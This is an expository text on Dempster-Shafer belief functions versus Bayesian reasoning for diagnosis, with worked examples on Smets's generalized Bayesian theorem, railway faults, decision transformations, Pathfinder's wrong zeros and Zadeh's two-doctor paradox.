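Smets found a way to turn likelihoods into masses on one frame. According to his annotated list, *Papers on Belief Functions and Uncertainty* (Smets, 2005), he first defined the method in a 1978 thesis on medical diagnosis. Smets (1993) presents the full theory under the name *generalized Bayesian theorem*. Xu and Smets (2013; first presented in 1994), in *Evidential Reasoning with Conditional Belief Functions*, state the formula for the plausibility of any set of diagnoses A after a finding f. When the expert's beliefs about the finding are ordinary probabilities, it becomes

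Pl(A | f) = 1 − the product of [1 − P(f | d)] over all d in A.

Before rescaling, the plausibility of a single diagnosis equals its likelihood. After F1, d1 has a plausibility of 0.8 and d2 has 0.4. The set "d1 or d2" has a plausibility of 1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88.

To understand the masses behind the formula, suppose the finding keeps each diagnosis with a probability equal to its likelihood, independently of the others. The mass of a set is then the probability that exactly its members remain. For example, F1 gives "d1 or d2" a mass of 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.288, the probability that d1 and d2 remain and d3 is eliminated. The mass of the empty set is the probability that all three are eliminated.

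| Set | F1 | F2 | Both | Both, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 0.432 | 0.060 | 0.173 | 0.384 |
| d2 | 0.072 | 0.210 | 0.173 | 0.384 |
| d3 | 0.012 | 0.140 | 0.029 | 0.064 |
| d1 or d2 | 0.288 | 0.090 | 0.055 | 0.121 |
| d1 or d3 | 0.048 | 0.060 | 0.009 | 0.020 |
| d2 or d3 | 0.008 | 0.210 | 0.009 | 0.020 |
| d1, d2 or d3 | 0.032 | 0.090 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Empty set | 0.108 | 0.140 | 0.549 | 0 |

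The program can get the figures for the two findings together in two ways. It can combine the F1 and F2 columns by intersecting sets and multiplying masses. Or it can multiply the likelihoods under each diagnosis, as simple Bayes does, which gives 0.24, 0.24 and 0.05, and then apply the theorem once. Both calculations give the same masses, so the method is consistent with the assumption that findings are independent given each diagnosis.

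After rescaling, the plausibilities of d1, d2 and d3 are 0.532, 0.532 and 0.111, still in the proportions 0.24 to 0.24 to 0.05. Without priors, the evidence supports d1 and d2 equally, and d3 is much less plausible.

The priors are also a mass function, with all the mass on single diagnoses. The intersection of {d1} with any other set is either {d1} or empty. Dempster's rule therefore multiplies the prior mass of d1 by the total mass of all the sets that contain d1, which is the plausibility of d1. The products for the three diagnoses are 0.5 × 0.532, 0.3 × 0.532 and 0.2 × 0.111. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.594, 0.356 and 0.050, which are exactly the simple-Bayes probabilities.

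Smets accepts this consequence in *Practical Uses of Belief Functions*, which describes belief functions as meant for problems where some of the data for a probability analysis are missing. When all the data are available, the builder should use them, and the model reduces to probability. Pathfinder had a prior for every disease and a likelihood for every disease and finding. With those inputs, a careful use of Dempster-Shafer theory would have produced the same output as simple Bayes but taken more work.

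Without priors, d1's belief of 0.384 and plausibility of 0.532 in the running case are not the lowest and highest probabilities that d1 could have. Its posterior would be close to 0 if d1 were extremely rare and close to 1 if nearly every patient had it. Smets distinguishes belief functions in his sense from lower bounds on an unknown probability, and he blames confusion between such interpretations for most of the errors in published analyses of Shafer's work.

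An uninformative finding can also reduce the program's apparent uncertainty. Suppose a third finding occurs in half of all patients, whatever their diagnosis. It halves the three combined likelihoods to 0.12, 0.12 and 0.025 but leaves their proportions unchanged, so it gives no reason to prefer any diagnosis. Yet the belief in d1 rises to 0.420 and its plausibility falls to 0.490, which shrinks the gap between them by about half. The effect disappears once the program adds a full set of priors, because then only the proportions matter.

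Smets's derivation also requires that the expert's beliefs about a finding under one diagnosis be distinct evidence from the expert's beliefs about it under another. This condition allows the method to multiply across diagnoses and fill in the masses for pairs and larger sets. Nathwani's numbers probably would not satisfy it, because he often judged several similar diseases together and gave them the same number. Complete priors remove this difficulty too, since the final answer then depends only on the plausibility of each single diagnosis.

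### Evidence for groups of diseases, and what it costs

The generalized Bayesian theorem starts from likelihoods for individual diseases. Gordon and Shortliffe were more interested in evidence that an expert states directly for a group of diseases, and the computation this requires can become a serious problem.

If each finding puts some mass on one group of diseases and the rest on the full list, two findings produce up to four intersections, three produce up to eight, and 30 can produce more than a billion. The number of different sets is also limited, but with 60 diseases the limit is far too high to help. A later paper, *Dempster's rule of combination is #P-complete*, shows that the problem is among the hardest in a very large class of counting problems, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case.

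Relations between several variables add to the number of masses that must be stored. Xu and Smets compare two ways of storing how one variable depends on another. A single belief function over all combinations of their values can need as many as 2^(a × b) masses, where a and b are the numbers of values. Storing a separate belief function on the dependent variable for each set of values of the other needs at most 2^(a + b). For ten diagnoses and a yes-or-no finding, the first form can need about a million masses and the second at most 4,096. Xu and Smets also consider the second form more natural for an expert, who can state what to believe about the finding when a given diagnosis is true and leave the other cases open.

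The structure of medical knowledge often keeps the number of sets small. Four diagnoses form 15 non-empty sets, but Gordon and Shortliffe expect only seven of them to interest a physician with a jaundice patient. These are each disease alone, the pair inside the liver, the pair outside it, and all four together, and they form a tree. Any two sets in a tree either share no members or one contains the other, so their intersection is either empty or already in the tree. A tree over 60 diseases has at most 119 sets, provided every group splits into at least two parts.

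In 1985 Gordon and Shortliffe published a scheme that uses such a tree. It first combines all the evidence in favour of sets in the tree, a step in which Dempster's rule creates no new sets. Evidence against a set is harder to combine. In the jaundice case, evidence against hepatitis supports "cirrhosis, gallstones or cancer", which is not in the tree. When an intersection is not in the tree, the scheme moves its mass to the smallest set in the tree that contains the intersection.

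For the jaundice patient, the approximation moves only one mass. The 0.127 that the exact result puts on "cirrhosis, gallstones or cancer" goes to the full list, whose mass rises from 0.055 to 0.182. The beliefs in the four diseases do not change, but the plausibility of hepatitis rises from 0.682 to 0.809 because the approximation has lost some of the evidence against it. Shafer and Logan's *Implementing Dempster's rule for hierarchical evidence* soon made the approximation unnecessary by giving an efficient algorithm that computes the exact result for evidence arranged in a tree.

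Pearl proposed a Bayesian alternative in *On evidential reasoning in a hierarchy of hypotheses* (1986). When evidence supports a group of diseases, a Bayesian program can multiply the probability of each disease in the group by the same likelihood ratio, then rescale all the probabilities. The expert does not have to divide the new evidence among the members, but the program needs a prior for each disease.

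Suppose hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones and cancer have priors of 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and that the liver test has a likelihood ratio of 2.5 for the pair "hepatitis or cirrhosis". Multiplying the first two priors by 2.5 and rescaling gives 0.526, 0.263, 0.158 and 0.053. Hepatitis is still twice as probable as cirrhosis.

Dempster's rule gives the same four numbers if it combines these priors with a mass of 0.6 on the pair and 0.4 on the full list. So for evidence of this kind, the two methods differ only when the priors are missing.

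## Expressing ignorance and choosing a diagnosis

Gordon and Shortliffe object to dividing belief equally, and their objection also applies to missing priors. When nobody has recorded how common three diagnoses are, a Bayesian program usually gives each a prior of 1/3. A clinic whose records show equal numbers of all three would enter the same priors, so the program cannot use them to determine whether a clinic has counted its patients.

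Belief functions can distinguish equal frequencies from ignorance. A clinic that has counted its cases and found three diagnoses equally common puts a mass of 1/3 on each. A clinic that has not counted its cases uses the vacuous belief function, which puts all the mass on the set of all three diagnoses, so each diagnosis has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1.

Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, argues that only the vacuous belief function represents complete ignorance. Suppose exactly one of three folded papers, labelled A, B and C, contains a true statement, and you have read none of them. You should believe in each equally, and Smets adds that you have no reason to believe in "A or B" more strongly than in C. No probability distribution meets both conditions, because equal probabilities would give "A or B" 2/3 and C only 1/3. The vacuous belief function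 meets both by assigning a belief of 0 to A, B, C and "A or B".

A Bayesian can reject the added condition, because most people would rather bet on two papers than on one. Smets would make the same bet, but he separates the beliefs a person holds from the probabilities the person uses to act, and only the probabilities have to behave like betting odds.

*Bayesian and Dempster-Shafer Reasoning for Knowledge-Based Fault Diagnosis* (Verbert, Babuška and De Schutter, 2017) describes a practical use for the distinction between uncommitted and evenly divided belief. If a program leaves much of the belief uncommitted, its builders may need to collect more knowledge about the faults. If it divides the belief evenly among the faults, better sensors may help more.

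### Splitting a disease into subtypes

Equal priors depend on how the list divides the diseases. Suppose the clinic in the running case has no records and starts with 1/3 for each diagnosis. After F1 and F2, simple Bayes gives 0.453 to d1, 0.453 to d2 and 0.094 to d3. A new textbook then splits d1 into two subtypes that produce the same findings equally often. Each of the four entries now gets a prior of 1/4, so d1 as a whole has a prior of 1/2 and a posterior of 0.623. The posterior of d2 falls to 0.312, although nobody has learned anything about the patient or how common the diseases are.

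The vacuous belief function avoids this problem because it gives d1 as a whole a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1 both before and after the split.

The problem can return when the program adds evidence. If it applies the generalized Bayesian theorem to all four entries, the plausibility of d1 rises from 0.532 to 0.725, because the theorem counts the likelihoods of the two subtypes as distinct evidence. The program can avoid this by calculating the masses for the original three diagnoses and then replacing d1 with the pair of subtypes wherever it occurs.

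Smets illustrates this kind of replacement with a piece of electrical equipment in which one circuit has failed. The circuit came from factory A or from factory B, whose circuits are of lower quality. Suppose the repairer assigns belief 0.3 to A and 0.7 to B. The repairer learns that A's circuits are green and B's are white or pink, and a sensor then shows that the broken circuit is not pink. Dempster's rule moves the 0.7 from "white or pink" to white, so the belief in A stays at 0.3. A Bayesian who had divided the 0.7 equally between white and pink would discard the 0.35 on pink, which would raise the probability of A to 0.46.

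Smets holds that the colour gives no reason to suspect factory A more than before. But if half of B's faulty circuits are pink, a report of "not pink" is evidence against B. The probability of A could be anything from 0.3, if none of B's faulty circuits are pink, to 1, if all of them are. Dempster's rule gives 0.3, which is correct if none are pink. The rule avoids the arbitrary equal split but gives an equally definite answer.

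### A fault on a railway track

Verbert and colleagues compare the methods on a track circuit, which uses an electric current in the rails to detect trains. If the rails conduct poorly, the circuit reports a train when there is none. The cause of the poor conduction is either a mechanical defect in the rail or an electrical disturbance. Two features help to separate these causes: how the current changes over time (linearly, exponentially, abruptly or intermittently) and which other sections have currents that vary with it (none, those on the same track, or all those nearby).

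The experts' knowledge has gaps. For example, they know that a rail defect develops exponentially with probability 0.85, but not how to divide the other 0.15. The Bayesian version fills each gap by maximum entropy, which here means dividing the 0.15 equally, while the belief-function version leaves it uncommitted.

| Knowledge | Bayesian version | Belief-function version |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 for each fault | All mass on "either fault" |
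| Rail defect, change over time | Exponential 0.85, other three 0.05 each | Exponential 0.85, any pattern 0.15 |
| Electrical fault, change over time | Abrupt 0.5, intermittent 0.5 | "Abrupt or intermittent" 1 |
| Rail defect, other sections | No correlation 1 | No correlation 1 |
| Electrical fault, other sections | Same track 0.7, other two 0.15 each | Same track 0.7, any pattern 0.3 |

The observations are uncertain too. One source gives "intermittent" a probability of 0.3 and "not intermittent" 0.7. Another indicates with certainty that the change is either abrupt or intermittent. A third supports correlation with the same track to degree 0.8.

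The Bayesian calculation divides the 0.7 for "not intermittent" equally among the other three patterns. After the second source rules out linear and exponential change, the evidence favours intermittent over abrupt change by 9 to 7. Both patterns are ten times as probable under an electrical fault as under a rail defect, so the time evidence multiplies the odds of an electrical fault by 10. The evidence about other sections multiplies them by 5.9. Even prior odds therefore become 59 to 1, a probability of 0.983.

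With belief functions, the time evidence puts a mass of 0.85 on the electrical fault and leaves 0.15 uncommitted. The evidence about other sections puts 0.8 on the electrical fault and leaves 0.2 uncommitted. Dempster's rule multiplies the uncommitted masses, which leaves 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 on "either fault" and 0.97 on the electrical fault.

A Bayesian can get nearly the same range without belief functions by keeping the even prior and the reading of the observations fixed and filling the gaps in the experts' knowledge in every possible way. The probability of an electrical fault then ranges from 0.968 to 1, compared with a belief of 0.97 and a plausibility of 1.

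The answers differ more when Verbert and colleagues change one rule to make an electrical fault always intermittent. The Bayesian probability is then 0.985. The belief-function version puts 0.718 on the electrical fault, 0.052 on the rail defect, 0.022 on "either fault" and 0.207 on the empty set. Verbert and colleagues suggest this conflict may come from an unreliable observation or a fault missing from the list. They attribute part of the difference to the first source, since the belief-function version moves the whole 0.7 for "not intermittent" to "abrupt", whereas the Bayesian version favours "intermittent". Giving the Bayesian version the same 7 to 3 preference for "abrupt" lowers its probability only to 0.973.

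The reported 0.207 understates the conflict. It matches a calculation that rescales the time evidence before adding the evidence about other sections, which discards a conflict of 0.595. Without this rescaling, the final conflict would be 0.679. A user who relies on the conflict as a warning needs to know when the program rescales.

Verbert and colleagues conclude that the better framework depends on the problem and the user's needs. They favour the Bayesian framework when knowledge is nearly complete, because it computes faster, its reasoning is easier to follow, and new knowledge is easier to add. They find the belief-function output more informative when knowledge is incomplete or conflicting. In their case study, they do not report which fault the track actually had, so the results can't show which framework diagnoses more accurately.

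### Bayesian ways of expressing doubt

A Bayesian who doubts the priors can do a sensitivity analysis, which means trying several priors to see whether the diagnosis changes. In the original railway case, the evidence multiplies the odds of an electrical fault by 59. If only one such conductance problem in ten is electrical, the probability of an electrical fault is 0.868 instead of 0.983. If only one in a hundred is, the probability falls to 0.373, and a rail defect becomes the better diagnosis.

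The belief of 0.97 needs the same caution. A mass of 0.97 on one fault and 0.03 on the set of both multiplies the prior odds of the first fault by 1/0.03, or about 33. If that fault's prior probability is one in a hundred, its posterior probability is only 0.25. The vacuous prior let the program produce an answer without data on how common the faults are, but a repair crew still needs that data.

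A system can also use a set of priors instead of a single prior and report the range of posteriors. Suppose that in the running case the physician knows only that each diagnosis accounts for at least 20 per cent of patients. After F1 and F2, the probabilities of d1 and d2 each lie between 0.24 and 0.71, and that of d3 lies between 0.05 and 0.24. No prior in the set makes d3 the most probable diagnosis, so the physician can set it aside and find out which of d1 and d2 is more common.

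Shafer (1992), in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, doubts that sets of probabilities solve the problem, because it may be easier to turn a vague guess into one precise probability than into a set that is just as precise and more complicated. He also thinks that the difficulty is often in knowing how relevant a guess is. Someone might guess the burglary rate in Los Angeles fairly well and still not know what it implies for a particular house on a sunny afternoon.

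### Belief and plausibility as probability bounds

A belief of 0.1 and a plausibility of 0.6 do not, in general, mean that the true probability is somewhere in between, and Pearl (1990) shows why in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*. However, for any belief function whose masses are all on non-empty sets, there are probability distributions that fit between the belief and plausibility values.

Some simple bounds on probabilities do not correspond to any belief function. Suppose a physician knows only that none of three diagnoses has a probability above 1/2. Each diagnosis should then have a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1/2, so each pair should have a belief of 1/2. Since the single diagnoses have no mass, each of the three pairs needs a mass of 1/2, but these add up to 1.5 and masses must sum to 1. Pearl finds the same difficulty in a situation common in medicine, where an expert knows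 how often a symptom occurs with and without a disease but knows nothing about the disease's prior probability.

Dempster's rule can also make the bounds too narrow. Pearl's example is the three prisoners puzzle. One of three prisoners will be executed, and each is equally likely to be chosen. The first asks a guard to name one of the other two who will go free, and the guard names the second. If the first prisoner is to die, the guard could have named either of the others, and the probability that he would name the second is unknown. The first prisoner's probability of execution is therefore between 0 and 1/2. Dempster's rule gives a belief and a plausibility of exactly 1/2. It would give the same values if the guard had named the third prisoner, so the first prisoner's belief that he will die rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever name the guard gives.

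Pearl considers it irrational for a belief to rise to the same level whichever answer comes back, because it should be at that level already. The original belief should lie between the two later ones, and he calls a violation of this principle a "spoiled sandwich". Someone who acted on such beliefs would pay for tests that could not help.

Shafer replies that Dempster's rule does not apply to the guard's answer. The rule requires that the pieces of evidence do not interact in a biased way, and the guard always chooses an answer that leaves the first prisoner in danger. He adds, following Nic Wilson, that sets of probabilities also violate Pearl's principle. In the puzzle, the probability goes from exactly 1/3 to a range of 0 to 1/2, whichever prisoner the guard names. Shafer's reply defends the rule, but it means that the builder of a diagnostic system has to ask how each finding came to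 be reported. A pathologist who reports mainly the confirming features selects evidence much as the guard did, and this would mislead a Bayesian program too.

Joseph Halpern and Ronald Fagin traced many of the difficulties to confusing two uses of belief functions. A belief function can describe a partly known probability, which new information should update, or it can represent a piece of evidence, which should be combined with other evidence. For the first use, they proposed a conditioning rule that gives the bounds obtained by updating every probability consistent with the belief function. In the broken-circuit example, their rule gives factory A a range from 0.3 to 1, while Dempster's rule gives exactly 0.3. Pearl objects that the program can't apply their rule to one finding at a time, because the rule gives the correct bounds only when all the findings are entered together. Shafer doesn't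 consider this a decisive fault, because he doubts that conditioning must always give the same result regardless of order.

In *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model*, Smets (2013; first presented in 1990) advises anyone who thinks an unknown probability exists to use upper and lower probabilities with their own conditioning rule. His version of the theory, the transferable belief model, assumes no such probability. In this model, belief in a diagnosis measures how much the evidence supports it, so Smets does not regard a mismatch with probability bounds as an error.

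The statistician Peter Walley interpreted a lower probability as a betting rate, the highest price a person would pay for a ticket worth 1 if the diagnosis is true. Shafer considers this interpretation incomplete because it does not explain what evidence would justify a given price or how to combine two pieces of evidence.

If belief is a probability of provability, as Pearl proposed, it may be the wrong number for diagnosis. In an example from Smets, a witness who is 70 per cent reliable testifies that a killer is male, which gives a belief of 0.7. A Bayesian who starts with equal probabilities for the sexes adds half of the remaining 0.3 and gets 0.85. Pearl argues that a diagnostician needs the Bayesian probability, because a repairer wants to know how likely a component is to be faulty, not how likely the evidence is to prove it faulty. Shafer answers that this probability sometimes does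 not exist, since it requires a prior for which there may be no good argument, but the repairer still has to choose a component to replace.

### From belief to decision

The simplest rule is to choose the diagnosis with the highest belief, but it ignores the mass on larger sets. Another of Pearl's examples shows how this can mislead. Mary has made a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Peter guesses which by tossing a coin. Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul's belief that he will win is 0, because neither result of the toss guarantees it. If he learns the filling, his belief rises to 1/2, whichever it is. The information is worthless to him, but a person who acted on belief alone would pay for it.

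The standard Bayesian rule is to maximise expected utility. The program multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds up the products, and recommends the action with the highest total. It may recommend treating a less probable disease if missing that disease would be much worse, though in Pathfinder the gain from using this rule was small. A belief function does not supply the probabilities the rule needs. Strat (2013; first presented in 1989) points out in *Making Decisions with Belief Functions* that no theory can recommend an action from insufficient information without a further assumption.

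Smets's assumption is the *pignistic transformation*, from the Latin for a bet. It divides each mass equally among the members of its set:

BetP(d) = the sum of m(A) / |A| over all sets A that contain d,

where |A| is the number of diagnoses in A. If some mass is on the empty set, the program first removes it and rescales the rest. For Paul, this gives a probability of winning of 1/2 both before and after he learns the filling.

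The *plausibility transformation*, associated with Barry Cobb and Prakash Shenoy, instead divides the plausibility of each single diagnosis by the sum of those plausibilities. Cobb and Shenoy (2003) argue in *A Comparison of Bayesian and Belief Function Reasoning* that Bayesian and belief-function models have roughly the same expressive power and that a suitable transformation can turn either kind into the other.

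The two transformations can favour different diagnoses. Suppose the evidence about a jaundice patient puts a mass of 0.4 on gallstones, 0.1 on hepatitis and 0.5 on "hepatitis or cirrhosis".

| Diagnosis | Belief | Plausibility | Pignistic | Plausibility transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallstones | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.267 |
| Hepatitis | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.350 | 0.400 |
| Cirrhosis | 0 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.333 |

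The pignistic transformation ranks gallstones first, while the plausibility transformation ranks hepatitis first. The right choice depends on what the masses mean. If they are bounds on a probability, gallstones have a probability of exactly 0.4, and the plausibility transformation gives them an impossible figure. If the masses represent evidence that still needs a prior, the plausibility transformation gives the same result as combining them with equal priors by Dempster's rule.

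Smets derived the pignistic transformation from a requirement about mixtures. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two friends will visit you. One always drinks coke, and the other drinks either wine or beer, but you don't know which. Coke should have a probability of 1/2, the chance that the first friend comes. The pignistic transformation gives 1/2 for coke and 1/4 each for wine and beer. The plausibility transformation gives each drink 1/3, which contradicts the known odds of the coin.

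The pignistic transformation gives stranger results than the plausibility transformation when the program combines evidence. Suppose a second, independent body of evidence has exactly the same masses as the first for the jaundice patient. The pignistic transformation puts gallstones first for each body of evidence alone, but after Dempster's rule combines them, hepatitis leads with 0.452 against 0.308. The plausibility transformation puts hepatitis first both before and after combination. It also gives the same answer whether the program transforms the evidence before or after combining it, as long as the program combines the transformed numbers by multiplying and rescaling. This is a good reason to prefer it for a program that collects many findings and adds priors later. The pignistic transformation is easier to defend if the masses already include everything known about how common the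 diseases are.

Under both transformations, splitting a disease into subtypes can change its probability. If the list splits hepatitis into two subtypes, the pignistic probability of hepatitis as a whole rises from 0.350 to 0.433, which puts it ahead of gallstones. Smets's remedy is to choose the list, which he calls the betting frame, to suit the decision at hand. If both subtypes need the same treatment, they should count as one entry.

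Smets accepts that different frames give different probabilities. In his example, a guard at a power plant knows nothing about two circuits, one with two possible states and the other with three. The first state of the two-state circuit gets a pignistic probability of 1/2, and the first state of the three-state circuit gets 1/3. The guard then reads in the manual that these two states always occur together, and Smets leaves both probabilities unchanged. The guard's belief in each state is 0, so his beliefs are consistent, but his bets may not be. If he bought a ticket on the two-state circuit's first state at 1/2 and sold one on the three-state circuit's first state at 1/3, he would lose 1/6 for certain. He can avoid this only by putting both bets on a common frame.

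### When to order another test

Some decision rules use the uncommitted mass directly instead of dividing it. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) reviews rules for choosing under complete ignorance. The maximin rule ranks actions by their worst outcomes. The Hurwicz rule uses an average of the worst and best outcomes, weighted by how pessimistic the decision-maker is. The Laplace rule averages all outcomes equally.

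Denœux shows that the Laplace rule can make a decision depend on something irrelevant. An investor compares stocks under three economic scenarios, and one stock has the highest average payoff, 41, against 40.3 for another. If the investor splits the first scenario into "with life on Mars" and "without life on Mars", the averages become 36.25 and 42.5, which reverses the choice. Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz proved that, under some regularity assumptions, a rule that avoids this problem and meets three other conditions can depend only on the best and worst outcomes of each action.

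Most methods for belief functions combine rules of this kind with expected utility. Suppose the evidence puts a mass of 0.7 on hepatitis and 0.3 on "hepatitis or cirrhosis". Treating for hepatitis at once does 10 units of harm if the patient has cirrhosis and none otherwise. Testing first to tell the two diseases apart and then giving the right treatment does 2 units of harm. Immediate treatment is better if the probability of cirrhosis is below 0.2.

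| How the program handles the 0.3 | Weight on cirrhosis | Expected harm of treating now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pignistic transformation | 0.15 | 1.5 | Treat |
| Plausibility transformation | 0.231 | 2.31 | Test |
| Worst outcome in each set | 0.3 | 3 | Test |
| Best outcome in each set | 0 | 0 | Treat |

If good records showed that 15 per cent of such patients have cirrhosis, an expected-utility maximiser would treat at once. Using the pignistic transformation leads to the same action even when the 15 per cent comes only from halving an uncommitted mass of 30 per cent. A decision-maker using the Hurwicz criterion would order the test if the weight on the worst outcome were above two thirds.

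A Bayesian can also justify more investigation without belief functions, by calculating the value of a test. A test is worth ordering if its result could change the treatment and the expected reduction in harm exceeds the test's cost. If the probability of cirrhosis could be anything from 0 to 0.3, the best action is in doubt because it changes at 0.2. Looking up how common cirrhosis is in such patients might settle which action is best more cheaply than the test. If the range were 0 to 0.1, or if both diseases needed the same treatment, neither the lookup nor the test would be worth the cost.

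Verbert and colleagues recommend gathering more information, or making a conservative decision, when the output is incomplete. They add that a large uncommitted mass can indicate a fault at an early stage, since severe faults usually show more clearly in the data. But the evidence can be insufficient even when the gap between belief and plausibility is small. Dempster's rule left no gap for the broken circuit, although the fraction of pink circuits was unknown, and with the generalized Bayesian theorem an uninformative finding can halve the gap. Before a program recommends treatment based on a narrow gap, its builder should vary the priors and the missing likelihoods and check that the recommendation stays the same.

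## When every diagnosis gets zero

If an expert states that a finding never occurs with a disease, simple Bayes multiplies the probability of the disease by zero when that finding is reported, and no later finding can raise it again. This is correct if the finding really never occurs with the disease. But sometimes a patient's findings together reduce the probability of every disease on the list to zero, and the program has no diagnosis left.

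The running case shows how this happens if it keeps its priors but has new likelihoods and a third finding, F3.

| Diagnosis | Prior | F1 | F2 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| d2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| d3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Each finding eliminates a different diagnosis, so any two findings leave one. F1 and F2 leave d1, F1 and F3 leave d2, and F2 and F3 leave d3. If the patient shows all three findings, the product for every diagnosis is zero. The sum S is also zero, so the simple Bayes calculation becomes 0 divided by 0.

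With one fewer finding entered, the program gave a diagnosis a probability of 1. A pathologist who stopped there would have seen no sign of a problem, even though the "certain" diagnosis would have depended on which two findings they happened to enter.

Odds-likelihood updating returns a posterior of zero for every diagnosis in this patient, because F3 has a likelihood ratio of 0 for d1, F2 for d2, and F1 for d3. Heckerman rescaled the posteriors because they did not sum to 1, but posteriors that total zero cannot be rescaled to sum to 1.

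A likelihood ratio can also be infinite. Suppose a fourth finding occurs in 20 per cent of patients with d1 and in nobody else. Its ratio for d1 is 0.2 / 0, so a single report of it makes d1 certain. If the patient also shows F3, the program has to multiply infinity by zero, which is undefined. Certainty factors fail here too, because the two findings have factors of +1 and −1, and MYCIN's combining rule then divides 0 by 0.

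The naive Dempster-Shafer method gives d1, d2 and d3 beliefs of 0.908, 0.629 and 0.690, which rescale to 0.408, 0.282 and 0.310. It still gives an answer because, as Heckerman noted, it ignores evidence that rules a disease out. The output looks like an ordinary uncertain diagnosis, but according to the expert's numbers, no disease on the list can produce all three findings. Always giving an answer is not an advantage, because the method would also ignore a correct exclusion.

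Dempster's rule on a single frame of three diagnoses does take account of the exclusions. After F1 and F2, all the mass is on d1. F3 puts no mass on any set that contains d1, so every product falls on the empty set. The conflict K is 1, so the rule is undefined. When simple Bayes and the generalized Bayesian theorem start from the same likelihoods, they fail for the same patients.

### How a real patient becomes impossible

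The patient exists, so at least one of the statements in the program or in the pathologist's report must be false. The expert may have said "never" about a finding that is only rare. If a finding occurs in one in 200 patients with a disease, an expert who has seen 200 such patients has a 37 per cent chance of never having seen it.

The pathologist may also misread a feature, and then even a zero that the expert assigned correctly can wrongly rule out a disease. Some diseases are defined partly by a feature. In Heckerman's book, one type of lymphoma is ruled out if medium-sized and large lymphoid cells make up less than half of all cells in the section. A pathologist who estimates 45 per cent when the true figure is 55 will wrongly eliminate this disease.

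Pathfinder's belief network contained another set of correct zeros. A special node checked whether the shares of six cell types could add up to 100 per cent, and it gave impossible combinations a probability of zero under every disease. If a pathologist reported that small lymphoid cells and plasma cells each made up more than 90 per cent of the tissue, every disease would get zero, correctly indicating a mistake in the report.

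The list may be missing a disease. If a fourth disease commonly causes F1, F2 and F3, patients who have it will get zeros for d1, d2 and d3. Those zeros are accurate, but they don't identify the disease the patient has.

The patient may also have two diseases. If each disease produces its findings independently of the other, a patient with both d1 and d3 shows F1 with probability 0.8, F2 with probability 0.65 and F3 with probability 0.7. All three findings occur together in 36 per cent of such patients, although neither disease alone can produce all three.

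A false assumption of independence cannot create an exact zero by itself. If a disease never produces F3, it never produces F3 together with anything else, however the findings are related. But the assumption can make a product far too small, and a computer may then round it to zero. In single-precision arithmetic, multiplying sixteen likelihoods of 0.001 gives zero. A program can avoid this rounding by adding logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities.

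### Wrong zeros in Pathfinder

Lecture notes on Pathfinder repeat the claim that wrong zeros made the program misdiagnose 10 per cent of cases. The figure comes from preliminary tests that Heckerman mentions in his book, where he gives it as "over 10 percent". He does not say how many cases the team tested or how it chose them. The figure does not appear in his 1988 comparison of the three methods, where two of the 26 cases produced all-zero distributions. The 10 per cent figure suggests that the problem was serious in one early program, but it is a weaker guide to how often the problem occurs in expert systems.

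The misdiagnosed cases need not have produced all-zero distributions. A wrong zero for the patient's true disease is harder to notice when other diseases have nonzero values, because the program gives a normal-looking list that omits the right answer.

The best-documented probabilities wrongly set to zero concern epithelioid clusters, which are clusters of immune cells. Nathwani had once ruled them out for most of the diseases, so a pathologist who reported even a few would eliminate most of the list at once. Heckerman and Nathwani recall that this made the program do badly in many cases of the 1988 comparison.

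Heckerman's book is inconsistent about when Nathwani reassessed the rare events, so it is unclear how well the reassessment worked. The book's history of the project places it after the 1988 comparison, but according to other passages, the comparison tested the reassessed version. If those passages are right, a careful review of the rare events still missed the epithelioid clusters.

Many zeros remained in Pathfinder's later belief network, but the theorem that allowed Heckerman to join small networks into a large one requires every probability to be above zero. Nathwani therefore spent more than eight hours checking the large network by hand, which he called "quite painful".

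Correcting a zero in a network can also leave other zeros behind. For example, the absence of necrosis had a probability of zero in cat scratch disease. The builders therefore never asked how often karyorrhexis, the breaking up of cell nuclei, occurs in that disease without necrosis, and they filled the unused entries with zeros. If the expert later decides that necrosis can be absent and changes only that number, the disease will still get zero as soon as the pathologist reports anything about karyorrhexis in a node without necrosis. Heckerman and Nathwani made several errors of this general kind, one of which made the network do worse than simple Bayes in one of their 53 test cases. Heckerman suggested that the software warn the user when a change from zero calls for new probabilities.

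### Zadeh's two doctors

When the conflict K is nearly total but still below 1, Dempster's rule gives an answer that can be startling. In Zadeh's example, two doctors examine the same patient. One gives meningitis a mass of 0.99, the other gives concussion 0.99, and both give a brain tumour 0.01. Every product falls on the empty set except the one for the tumour, 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. K is therefore 0.9999, and dividing 0.0001 by 1 − K gives the tumour a mass of 1.

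*Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) objects that the rule turns an insignificant agreement into complete certainty. *DSmT*, which argues for a different theory of combination, also criticises the rule for making the tumour certain however small its two masses are, even if they are one in a million.

Bayes' theorem gives the same result if the doctors' numbers are proportional to the likelihoods of two independent findings. With equal priors for the three diseases, the products are 0 for meningitis, 0 for concussion and 0.0001 for the tumour, so the tumour's probability is 1 after rescaling. Other priors give the same result unless the tumour's prior is zero. So the example is not a reason to prefer simple Bayes to Dempster's rule.

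The doctors agree only that a tumour is improbable, although *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* describes them as agreeing that the patient does not have one. Each doctor also declares the other's favoured diagnosis impossible, and if both are right about that, a tumour is the only disease left. This conclusion seems absurd because nobody believes that two competent doctors could both be that sure.

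The result changes quickly if each doctor allows a small probability for the other's diagnosis and takes it from his own favourite.

| Probability each doctor gives the other's diagnosis | Combined probability of a tumour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 0.835 |
| 0.0001 | 0.336 |
| 0.001 | 0.048 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 |

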